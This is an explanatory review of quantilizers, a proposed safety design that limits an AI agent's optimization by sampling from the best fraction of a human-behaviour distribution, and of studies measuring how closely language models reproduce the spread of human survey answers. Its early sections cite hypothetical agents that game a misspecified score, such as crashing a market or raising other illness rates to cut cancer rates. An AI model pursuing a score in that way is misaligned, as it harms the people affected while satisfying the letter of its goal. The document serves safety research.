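# How faithfully language models reproduce the distribution of human behaviour, and what that means for quantilizers

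## Quantilizers, human imitation and how closeness to humans is measured

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI agent. Its designers supply a base distribution, which gives every available action a probability. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together hold a set share of the probability, such as a tenth, and draws one of those at random. An ordinary optimizer would take the top-scoring action instead. The usual suggestion for the base distribution is human behaviour. The quantilizer would then choose a high-scoring action that a person might plausibly have taken.

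Nobody has a table of how likely people are to take each possible action, so a model would have to estimate these probabilities. Large language models are the obvious candidates because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. Researchers have compared them with people in opinion polls, laboratory experiments, recorded games and creative writing, mostly for reasons unrelated to quantilizers. The comparisons matter for quantilizers because the safety argument assumes there is good reason to trust the base distribution.

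### The definition and the bound

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in a 2015 paper, *Quantilizers*. She started from a known problem with agents that maximize expected utility, which is that if the utility function leaves out something the operators care about, the maximizing action may sacrifice it. For example, nothing in the goal of a program designed only to make money on the stock market rules out crashing the market. *New paper*, the MIRI post that announced Taylor's work, adds a medical example. An AI system meant to lower cancer rates could score well by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Hardly anyone trying to fight cancer would do this, so a base distribution built from human behaviour gives the plan almost no probability, and a quantilizer rarely picks it, however high it scores.

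A quantilizer chooses among actions using each action's probability under the base distribution, P(a), and its score, U(a). It sorts the actions by U and, starting with the best, adds up their probabilities until the total reaches q, a number between 0 and 1. Each action inside this cutoff gets probability P(a)/q. An action that straddles the cutoff gets the probability still needed to bring the total to one, and everything below it gets zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the definition in this form and notes that the quantilizer imitates the base distribution when q = 1 and, as q approaches 0, takes the best-scoring action that has nonzero probability under the base distribution.

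A quantilizer needs a rule for handling tied actions. Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the probability at the threshold among them in proportion to P. The second rule seems better suited to language models, because a coarse score, such as marks out of ten, could leave thousands of different texts tied at the threshold.

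Since no action gets more than P(a)/q, a quantilizer makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it was. With q = 0.1, something that happens once in 1,000 draws from the base distribution happens at most once in 100 draws from the quantilizer. Average harm obeys the same limit. Let c(a) be the cost of action a, which can be any quantity that is never negative, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. Multiply both sides of Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q by c(a), sum over all actions, and the result is

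$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[c(a)].$$

The average cost of drawing from the top 10% is therefore at most ten times that of acting from the base distribution, and the average cost of drawing from the top 1% is at most a hundred times as high. This holds even if nobody writes down c. The operators only have to believe that the base distribution's average cost is small, which requires much less of them than specifying everything they value.

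Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee. A strategy that must keep expected cost to at most 1/q times the base level, whatever the cost function, cannot give any action more than 1/q times its base probability, because all the cost might come from that one action. Under that cap, a strategy gets the highest expected score by giving the best action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which is what a quantilizer does. Carey adds the corollary that there is no limit to how badly a strategy may perform if it gives any probability to an action with P(a) = 0, which matters a good deal for imperfect imitation.

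The bound can also be used to choose q from the amount of error the operators will tolerate. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) start from a trusted distribution on which the score overestimates true value by some known amount on average. If that amount is 0.01 and the operators will tolerate 0.1, they can keep the top tenth. Demski and Garrabrant are not very hopeful about doing this in practice. They ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate the average error. They also warn that lowering q seems to improve performance while it adds risk, until something fails, possibly all at once.

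The formula is also limited because it covers harms but not forgone benefits. Suppose a clinic's score is patients seen per hour. The slow doctors may be the thorough ones, so a quantilizer that keeps only the working habits of the fastest tenth may lose that thoroughness, and the bound doesn't count the loss. Carey makes this precise by splitting true performance into the explicit score U and an implicit part I that the score omits. Carey assumes that the demonstrators do tolerably well on the implicit part, so that I averages at least −k under the base distribution. If the implicit part is never positive, so that the score errs only by overrating actions, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the implicit part can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. If it is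 bounded below but can be very large on the positive side, either plain imitation or plain optimization guarantees more than the quantilizer does.

The other condition concerns repeated decisions. MIRI concedes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes five successive decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of five actions 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. The natural remedy is to treat a whole plan as one action and quantilize once, which for a language model means ranking complete answers. Quantilizing at every word of a long answer would make the bound too loose to be useful.

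### Why human behaviour, and why a model of it

A base distribution has to be safe to sample from many times, and its best fraction has to contain something useful. Random behaviour doesn't meet the second requirement. A humanoid robot that receives random motor commands will twitch on the floor, and so few command sequences produce a cup of coffee that q would have to be tiny. Limiting the risk to 1/q times that of the base distribution would then offer no real protection. Human behaviour meets both requirements passably. People make coffee, and they mostly avoid disasters while making it, or at least cause only disasters of a size the world already copes with. MIRI describes a quantilizer over human actions as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

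Nobody has recorded these probabilities, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post that develops one idea from Taylor's paper, proposes training a generative model on what people do, describing the task in a prompt, and sampling from the model. The prompt might introduce a good person who wants to accomplish the task and is about to explain how. The post acknowledges that the model may still produce the plan of someone who only thinks he is good. To quantilize, one then samples many plans and keeps a high-scoring one.

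A quantilizer can work from samples alone, by drawing N plans, ranking them and picking at random from the best qN. On average the batch contains N·P(a) copies of plan a, and each copy has at most a 1/(qN) chance of being picked, so the probability of choosing plan a is at most P(a)/q. This bound holds without calculating any plan's probability, even when qN is 1, which is the familiar practice of taking the best of N samples. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about a hundred samples for each decision, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that such a modest gain is competitive with simply training a larger model for longer.

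Selection, then, is easy to implement, but a distribution worth selecting from is hard to get. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, who was defending a rival proposal for risk-averse AI, called training a quantilizer an open problem. Carey ran into part of this problem in experiments with simulated control tasks and a pinball game. The learning algorithm had access only to recorded human play, which is a sample from the base distribution, and the networks trained on it only approximated the quantilizer that the theorems describe. The theorems don't cover the error from either the sampling or the approximation. The factor 1/q limits how far a quantilizer can depart from the distribution it samples, so when a model supplies that distribution, the factor does not by itself limit how far the quantilizer departs from human behaviour.

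RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, a note on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that a generator of human-like text already resembles a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the chance that a human would have written the prompt. This is because a prompt restricts the model to a small part of all human text. If one document in a billion opens in a given way, conditioning on that opening can make what follows a billion times as common as it is in human writing overall. Whether this is alarming depends on which distribution is used as the baseline. Someone who trusts what people write in that very situation can use the conditional distribution instead of human writing overall. But the objection applies to prompts that describe an extraordinarily gifted scientist with a cure for everything, because they have few or no real human continuations.

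### Which human distribution

"What a human would do" can mean at least two things. It can mean how answers are spread across a population, as when a thousand people are asked the same question. It can also mean how often one person would pick each option if they faced the same choice many times. For example, a town may split 60 to 40 between coffee and tea even though each resident orders the same drink every morning.

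The choice affects what a quantilizer finds in the tail. Suppose one person in 10,000 would steal if put in charge of a firm's payments. A quantilizer over the whole population with q = 0.001 might steal up to one time in ten if the score favours stealing. A quantilizer over a single bookkeeper of proven honesty can amplify only that bookkeeper's lapses. Narrowing to one trusted person would be safer, except that one person's behaviour may vary so little that there is almost no distribution left to sample from.

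Readers of the proposal have objected that a very good predictor of one person in one situation should be nearly certain what that person will do. If it gives 99.9% to a single action, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still takes that action at least 90% of the time and gains very little. With a smaller q, it starts to choose among the remaining 0.1%. A poor predictor's deviations from certainty reflect the learning algorithm more than the person, so the quantilizer would be selecting among the model's mistakes. The person could randomize on purpose to create some spread, though it is unclear how anyone would do that sensibly over complex plans.

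The best reply so far is to vary the conditions from which a person starts and collect the actions that result. One could reorder the options, present them differently, make the room slightly warmer or colder, or suppose that the person has just been thinking of some random word. People who follow one plan have usually never thought of most of the alternatives, so these changes can bring different ideas to mind while leaving the person's judgement the same. The reply includes its own counterexample, since changing the temperature is a poor way to generate variety in a decision about whether to wear a jacket, and its proponent did not claim to have a great answer. Researchers also cannot compare a model with this distribution, because the real person met the situation only once, under one set of conditions, and no data exist for the variations. A population's answers are easier to collect,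 and they supply most of the human data with which researchers have compared language models.

Language models blur the distinction because a prompt rarely settles who is writing. The spread of a model's continuations therefore combines differences between possible writers with variation in what each might write. Adding details about the writer should narrow this mixture. The survey studies test, among other things, whether it narrows to something like the right person or group.

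### Two kinds of model and three ways to read them

A pretrained model is a language model trained only to predict text. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. (The literature often calls this a "base model", but "base" has a different meaning in "base distribution".) Companies then usually train the model further to act as an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare responses, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The result is a post-trained model, and nearly every chatbot in public use is one. A pretrained model that has learned its task well produces a typical continuation,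 including errors and bad temper. Post-training instead rewards good answers, and there is no reason to expect the responses people like best to have the same distribution as the responses people give.

Researchers get a distribution out of either kind of model in one of three ways. The most direct is to ask the same question many times in separate sessions and count the answers. The result depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the samples follow the model's probabilities, and lower values favour the more likely tokens. At 0 the model always returns its most likely token, so a study run at that setting finds no variation, whatever the model has learned. Counting is also imprecise for rare answers. With 100 samples, the estimate for an answer with a probability of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, and an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples could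 still have a true probability of nearly 0.3%.

For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can read off the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B" and "C" as the next token. One pass through the model gives exact probabilities, even when they are small. However, they depend on the wording and the order of the options, and a preference for the letter A can be mistaken for an opinion. The method also does not extend to essays or plans, because the same idea can be phrased in too many ways to add up all their probabilities. Some commercial providers reveal only the few largest token probabilities, or none at all.

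The third way is to ask the model to estimate what percentage of American adults would choose each option. These estimates draw on whatever the training text contained about public opinion, and they can be accurate even when the model's own samples look nothing like them. Reported success "at predicting human responses" sometimes refers to the accuracy of these estimates.

A quantilizer has to draw actions, and a correct statement that 10% of people would do something doesn't supply the action itself. If the options fit on a short list, one could sample from them by feeding the stated percentages or the token probabilities to a random number generator. This doesn't work for the tasks that make quantilizers interesting, such as writing a research plan, because there is no list of options to sample from.

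### Measuring the distance

A model can rank the answers to a question correctly and still reproduce the human distribution poorly. For example, 60% of people might give the first answer, 30% the second and 10% the third, while the model gives them 90%, 8% and 2% of the time.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum of −p ln p over the answers, in units called nats. With three possible answers, it ranges from 0, when one answer has all the probability, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, when all three are equally likely. The human distribution has an entropy of about 0.90 nats and the model's about 0.38. This difference is an example of variance compression, the tendency of model responses to vary less than the human responses they stand for. In its extreme form, mode collapse, nearly all the probability is on one answer. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer has which probability,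 so a model that gave the three answers 10%, 60% and 30% would match the human entropy exactly but have the wrong probability for every answer.

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities two distributions give each answer, here ½ × (0.30 + 0.22 + 0.08) = 0.30. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A score of 0 is too strict a standard for real data, because two random samples of 100 people each from the same 60/30/10 population will differ by about 0.07 on average through chance alone.

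KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and its value depends on which distribution is used to predict the other. If h stands for the human probabilities and m for the model's, the divergence from human to model, KL(h‖m), is the sum of h ln(h/m), which averages over the answers that people give. The reverse, KL(m‖h), is the sum of m ln(m/h), which averages over the answers that the model gives. In the example they are 0.31 and 0.23 nats, a small difference. They differ much more when one side gives an answer that the other never or hardly ever gives, as with two further imaginary models. One copies the human proportions but puts a tenth of its probability on a fourth answer that no person gives. The other gives only answers that people give, but almost never gives the rarest of them.

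| Distribution over four answers (%) | Entropy | TV from humans | KL(h‖m) | KL(m‖h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: 60 / 30 / 10 / 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compressed model: 90 / 8 / 2 / 0 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Model with a non-human answer: 54 / 27 / 9 / 10 | 1.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 | infinite |
| Model that nearly omits an answer: 66.6 / 33.3 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

The last two models are equally far from the human distribution by TV. KL(h‖m) is more than three times as large for the omission as for the invention, and KL(m‖h) is infinite for the invention.

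The asymmetry matters because pretraining minimizes the first of these two divergences. The prediction loss on a piece of human text is −ln m, where m is the probability the model gave to that text. Averaged over human text, this loss equals the entropy of the human distribution, which training cannot change, plus KL(h‖m). The loss is large whenever people do something to which the model gave almost no probability. If the model's probability for the third answer in the table fell from one in a thousand to one in a million, the divergence would rise from 0.37 to about 1.06, and it has no upper limit. Giving probability to things people never do increases the divergence only by leaving less for real answers, so a non-human answer with a probability of 1% adds 0.01 nats. Where data are thin, a model therefore does better by spreading a little probability over many continuations, some of which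 nobody would write. This is harmless for most uses, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 keeps only 1% of the model's probability, and non-human continuations could make up all of it.

The reverse divergence would detect such leaks, but calculating it requires the human probability of whatever the model produces. For a survey question with four answer options, researchers can estimate that probability from people's answers. They can't count occurrences of a paragraph of free text that no person has ever written, so they have to rely on human judges, on classifiers that try to tell machine text from human text, or on sorting responses into broad categories and comparing those.

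## Opinion surveys and the loss of variation

To run a simulated survey, a researcher describes a person to a language model, asks a poll question and records how the model answers on that person's behalf. The researcher repeats this for a few thousand descriptions and compares the pooled answers with a real poll. The descriptions are usually based on people who took the real poll, so each simulated respondent has a human counterpart of the same age, sex, party and so on.

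### The first results

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced this method under the name "silicon sampling". They used GPT-3, a pretrained model that OpenAI released in 2020. The people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any electorate, so asking GPT-3 in general terms how Americans vote would give the wrong mixture of voters. Argyle and colleagues supplied the right mixture themselves. If V is a vote and B is a person's backstory, the simulated poll is

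$$P(V) = \sum_{B} P_{\text{model}}(V \mid B)\,P_{\text{survey}}(B),$$

and the model only has to get right how someone with a given backstory would vote.

The backstories came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. Each described a respondent in a few first-person sentences, including their race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and churchgoing. Each backstory ended with "In 2016, I voted for", or the equivalent for another year, and the researchers recorded the probability that a given candidate's name came next.

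| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

The last two columns treat the more likely candidate as the model's vote. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, but it still matched most individual votes in 2020. However, it got the direction of the change since 2016 wrong, with Trump's share rising by four points in the simulation and falling by more than six in the survey. The backstories also explain much of the agreement, because describing oneself as a strong Republican, for example, strongly predicts the vote. Agreement among strong partisans was 97% in all three years, but among independents who leaned towards neither party, the model did little better than chance.

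We also learn almost nothing about spread from vote choice. When there are only two options, a model that gets the share right has the whole pooled distribution right, even if it treats every voter's choice as certain.

### Too little spread within a question

When a question has more than two options, a model can match the average human answer without matching the distribution. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had ChatGPT adopt different personas and rate how warmly it felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings came close to those in the ANES for 2016–2020, but the synthetic data had too little variation and distorted correlations.

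*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows the problem for each answer option. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, answered a question about immigration on behalf of World Values Survey respondents. The researchers first gave it an eighth of the available facts about each person, then a quarter.

| Answer (%) | People | Model, an eighth of the profile | Model, a quarter of the profile |
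|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| Quite bad | 14.8 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.7 | 22.0 | 23.3 |
| Quite good | 31.2 | 35.2 | 44.2 |
| Very good | 10.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 |

Scored from 1 to 5, people's answers average 3.23 and those of the model with the fuller profile average 3.17. The averages are close, but the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions is 0.22, so more than a fifth of the model's probability would have to move to different answers to match the human distribution. About 18% of people chose one of the two extreme answers, while the model did so in 9% of its responses.

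The extra facts made the model better at guessing what each individual had said, but they made the pooled distribution slightly worse. TV rose from 0.20 to 0.22, and extreme answers became rarer. Accuracy can improve while variation shrinks because the best guess about a person is always the most common answer among similar people. If 60% of people with some profile say yes, a model that always answers yes for them is right 60% of the time, while a model that matches their distribution by answering yes 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time. Tuning an imitator for accuracy on individuals therefore pushes it, to some extent, towards variance compression.

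Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek models and seven Qwen3 models on four topics. Without any profile, TV ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, and larger models were not consistently closer to people. Profiles usually helped, with diminishing returns, though accuracy and TV moved in opposite directions in about a quarter of the tabulated steps. Simulating more people stopped helping after 50 to 100 respondents, because the simulated samples settled at a fixed distance from the real population, whereas a growing sample of real people keeps getting closer to it.

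A pooled distribution may even have about the right spread for the wrong reason. If Y is a numerical answer and B a backstory, the variance of the pooled answers splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid B)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid B]\big).$$

The first part is disagreement among people who share a backstory, and the second is the difference between backstories. A model can have too little of the first, offset by too much of the second.

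Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found this kind of imbalance in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. They compared the models with people on ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers US adults, and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries in their data. For each question, they calculated how much of the variation in answers a single trait explained. Political outlook explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real answers about their confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. The variety in a simulated population therefore comes largely from the descriptions the researcher fed in. An agent acting in one role for one employer would have only one description, so it would lose most of that variety.

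### The same answer on every call

Chen and colleagues also ran the same prompts twice at temperature 1. On the General Social Survey, Sonnet's answers differed between the two runs 1.1% of the time and Haiku's 2.6%.

When the models were given the same profile again, their answers matched in 97% to 99% of cases. People who share a profile disagree far more often. Chen and colleagues fitted statistical predictors to real answers, and the best one, a logistic regression on the same demographic facts, predicted a person's answer correctly 62% of the time. If that is close to the limit of what those facts can predict, two people with the same profile should agree at most about 62% of the time, because two independent draws can't match more often than the most common answer occurs. One person asked the same question twice would also be more consistent than two different people, but the models'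 answers should be compared with those of different people because the prompt contained only a profile that many people share.

Part of this sameness may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues told the model that it was simulating a respondent and asked it to "predict how this specific person would answer". A good predictor would give the most common answer every time. Asking for one plausible answer among many might produce more variety, but they did not try this.

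When asked to give a probability for every option instead of a single answer, the models came much closer to the human distribution. The gap is measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of KL divergence that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1. On the World Values Survey, Sonnet scored 0.274 when it gave single answers and 0.037 when it stated probabilities. On the US questions, Haiku's score fell from 0.090 to 0.011. So the models can describe much of the spread that their own answers lack, but a quantilizer needs the answers. If it drew a hundred answers from these models with a fixed profile, most would be the same, and it would have little to select among.

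Sonnet 4.6 was the frontier model in this comparison, and developers have since released stronger ones. The comparison offers little evidence that greater capability fixes the problem. Sonnet exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did, and Llama 70B did so more than Llama 8B when both gave single answers. But these are only two pairs of models, and how a company post-trains its models may matter more than their size.

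### Answers that do not belong to one person

A model can match the human distribution on every question in a survey and still produce respondents with unrealistic combinations of answers. Suppose half of a population is satisfied with life, half is happy, and these are the same people. A simulator that draws the two answers independently gets both percentages right, but half of its respondents are happy but dissatisfied, or satisfied but unhappy.

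Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, measured this with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B, on a European scale of human values and a questionnaire on teachers' confidence in their abilities. One of their measures was Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 when answers to related questions go up and down together. They first trained each model on survey answers one question at a time. On the values scale, the trained Qwen model very closely matched the human distribution of answers to each question in countries absent from the training data, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014. But its alpha differed from the human value by 0.49 on average, about half of the usual range.

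This version drew each answer without access to the others, so only the respondent's background could link them, and a large error was to be expected. The result mainly shows that success on single questions is no evidence of coherence. Letting the model see its earlier answers cut the error in alpha to 0.09 but raised the divergence on single questions to 0.045. Huang and colleagues reduced these to 0.03 and 0.014. They had one model estimate how common each answer is and another generate completed questionnaires, then reweighted the questionnaires until the answer frequencies matched the first model's estimates. The second model needed real people's answers, linked by respondent. In a separate test on unfamiliar questions, 1,000 training respondents were enough to reduce the error in alpha to 0.07.

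Argyle and colleagues had reported near-perfect correlations with GPT-3, but for an easier task. They gave the model a respondent's real answers to eleven questions and had it fill in the twelfth. The strength of association between the simulated answer and the real ones differed from that for the respondents' own twelfth answers by only 0.026 on average. This shows that GPT-3 could add an answer that fit a person's real ones, but not that it could produce a ​coherent set of answers unaided, since no simulated answer ever had to fit another.

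Coherence matters for quantilizers because the choices in a plan have to fit together. A model can match how often people make each choice and still produce combinations that almost no one would choose. For example, a cautious investor and a reckless one each have habits that keep them solvent or at least limit the damage, but a mixture of the two might borrow heavily and also skip the insurance.

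### How much is an artefact of the format

All of this assumes that a model's survey answers depend on the content of the question. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Some models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the paper corrected for these biases, the answers were close to random.

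If that holds generally, much reported agreement between models and people means very little. A model that picks evenly between two answers has a TV of 0 from a group that is split 50/50 and 0.30 from a group that is split 80/20. A researcher might conclude that the model shares the outlook of the divided group, even though its answers don't depend on the question. Reported disagreement is no more reliable. If the public is evenly divided, a model that picks the first option 90% of the time appears to hold a strong opinion, and the opposite opinion once someone reverses the list, and this habit would look exactly like variance compression.

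Chen and colleagues tested for position bias by reversing the order of the options. About 10% of the Claude models' answers on the General Social Survey changed, as did 14% of Sonnet's and 23% of Haiku's in a smaller check on the World Values Survey. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace a poll with a model, since the order should not matter and repeating the prompt changes so little. But about 90% of the General Social Survey answers stayed the same, so position can't explain most of the sameness in these two models. Position bias is a stronger objection to results from older and smaller models, and to any study that used only one ordering.

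The method of extracting an answer matters too. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on four US and German surveys. It used 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models in the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families. Some methods read the probabilities of the next token. Others forced the model to name one valid option, had it write out percentages, or let it answer freely, with the reply classified afterwards.

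Ahnert and colleagues found that next-token probabilities did badly. They varied the labels and order of the options and measured how well a model's answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, next-token probabilities scored 0.27 and a forced choice 0.74. Asking the model for percentages gave the closest overall match to subgroups' real distributions. Compared with next-token probabilities, it lowered TV by about 0.22 for the 2017 German election and about 0.30 for the 2025 one, but made no clear difference for the 2016 US election. The German reductions are as large as the whole error in the immigration example above. Making a model reason at length before answering did not consistently help.

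Every model in this comparison was post-trained, and Ahnert and colleagues suggest that post-training is one reason why the token probabilities match people so poorly. The result therefore doesn't discredit the probabilities that Argyle and colleagues read from GPT-3. But the results of a study that uses a single method reflect that method as well as the model. The claim that a model has lost the variation in human opinion is strongest if it holds across several orderings and more than one way of asking, and few of the findings above have been tested in both respects.

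### From opinions to actions

A quantilizer needs a distribution of what people do, but surveys record what people say. In the World Values Survey, for example, respondents say how justifiable they think it is to avoid paying a fare on public transport, which doesn't show how many people dodge fares. An imitator could reproduce these answers perfectly and still predict fare dodging poorly.

An agent would also face decisions that nobody had tested. In *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) show how to estimate how large the error on a new question is likely to be. For each tested question, they put a confidence interval around the human figure and take the largest error consistent with that interval. They then sort these errors across questions and adjust for the intervals that miss the true value. The resulting curve gives, for example,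 a level that the error should stay below on 80% of new questions.

They applied the method to GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B on 235 questions from the World Values Survey. All four did better than random answers on more than 80% of the questions and had much larger errors on the rest. GPT-4o was the most consistent, with GPT-5 mini close behind. The method is closer than an average score to what a safety case would need, because it concentrates on the bad cases. But even with 235 questions, the statistical margin is about ten percentage points, so the guarantee can't cover the worst tenth of questions. Comparing average answers, as they did here, also ignores lost variation. The guarantee covers only new questions drawn from the same pool as the tested ones, so it doesn't extend to the decisions of an agent running a business.

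Surveys with fixed options also hide non-human outputs, because researchers block or discard them before comparing the model with people. Several of the methods that Ahnert and colleagues compared prevent the model from producing anything outside the list of options. When a model does give another response, researchers usually count it as invalid and leave it out of the main comparison. Llama 8B gave invalid responses in 85% of its attempts to state probabilities on the World Values Survey, though most of those failures were probably bad formatting.

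The samples are also too small to provide much information about rare answers. Lin and colleagues drew 200 simulated answers to each question and compared them with at most 500 human ones. An answer with a true probability of one in a thousand will be missing from 200 model samples 82% of the time and from 500 human answers 61% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give that answer up to one time in ten.

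## Minority groups and minority opinions in simulated surveys

A minority can be a small social group, such as widowed people or Mormons, or the people who give a rare answer, whatever group they belong to. A simulation can get one right and the other wrong. If 70% of a small church opposes a law and a model simulates every member as opposing it, the model reproduces the church's majority view but omits the other 30%. Another model might get the national share of supporters right but assign them to the wrong churches. Rare answers matter more directly for a quantilizer, which keeps only a small part of a distribution, but researchers studied groups first.

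### Which groups fit worst

The usual starting point is OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used it to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. They read each model's next-token probabilities for the answer options and scored its representativeness of a group as

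$$R = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(m_q, h_q)}{N_q - 1}\right),$$

where m and h are the model's and the group's distributions over the N answers to question q. W is the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale it has to go. TV ignores the steps. If a whole group answers "a great deal", TV is 1 both for a model that always answers "a fair amount" and for one that always answers "not at all", while W is 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

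| Group | davinci (pretrained) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Never married | 0.795 | 0.699 |
| Widowed | 0.777 | 0.694 |
| Protestant | 0.787 | 0.694 |
| Mormon | 0.769 | 0.696 |
| Orthodox Christian | 0.752 | 0.692 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Santurkar and colleagues identify people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons as poorly represented by all nine models, although davinci represented Orthodox Christians even less well. The differences between groups are small compared with the models' overall error. On a four-point scale, davinci's answers are about 0.69 of a step from those of older people and 0.62 from those of young people. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was.

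The scores are also less informative than they look. If a group splits 40/30/20/10 over four answers, a model that ignores the question and spreads its probability evenly scores 0.83. This may be why ada, a model one five-hundredth the size of davinci, had the best score for most groups. It would fit with what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, that such models' answers were close to random after correction for the position and label of the answer options. When a model answers almost evenly, a group can score badly just because its opinions are lopsided, or because the poll reached few of its members and its measured percentages are noisy.

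Telling the models which group to portray raised most scores, but the gaps between groups remained. With this prompting, AI21's j1-grande scored 0.866 for Protestants and 0.799 for atheists.

Later models seem better at reproducing differences between groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, each given a few examples, got the direction of group differences right about 83% and 81% of the time, against 77% for a statistical model that used only demographics. Their total variation distance (TV) from the real opinion distributions was about 0.06. But direction is a lenient test, because a model that has 0% of one group and 100% of another agreeing passes even if the real figures are 45% and 55%.

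### An outsider's view of the group

A model may also describe a group as outsiders imagine it, and fixed answer options can hide this mistake. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, looked for it in free-text answers. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers prompted GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to speak as a member of each group, collected 100 answers per group and question, and checked whether these were more like the group's own answers or the outsiders' imitations.

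The researchers asked what it is like to have a given identity in America and made 24 comparisons per group, using six measures of similarity on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to its members' own answers in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the result held in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people but only 15 for White people. GPT-4's answer about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision illustrates the effect, since it mentioned not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase one positively.

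Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to how rarely people state their identity in what they write. Text that names a group is therefore often about the group and written by someone outside it. If so, a typical name should work better in a prompt than a label, and to some extent it does. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the answers closer to what Black participants had written, though there were exceptions, and using names helped less for White men and women. A base distribution would have the same problem, since a prompt for the actions of "a careful nurse" may produce what people who aren't nurses think a careful nurse does.

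The second finding is flattening, or too little variety within a group. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of five answer categories in 100 attempts, though GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, whereas people classified their own. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made the wording more varied, but only because the text stopped making sense.

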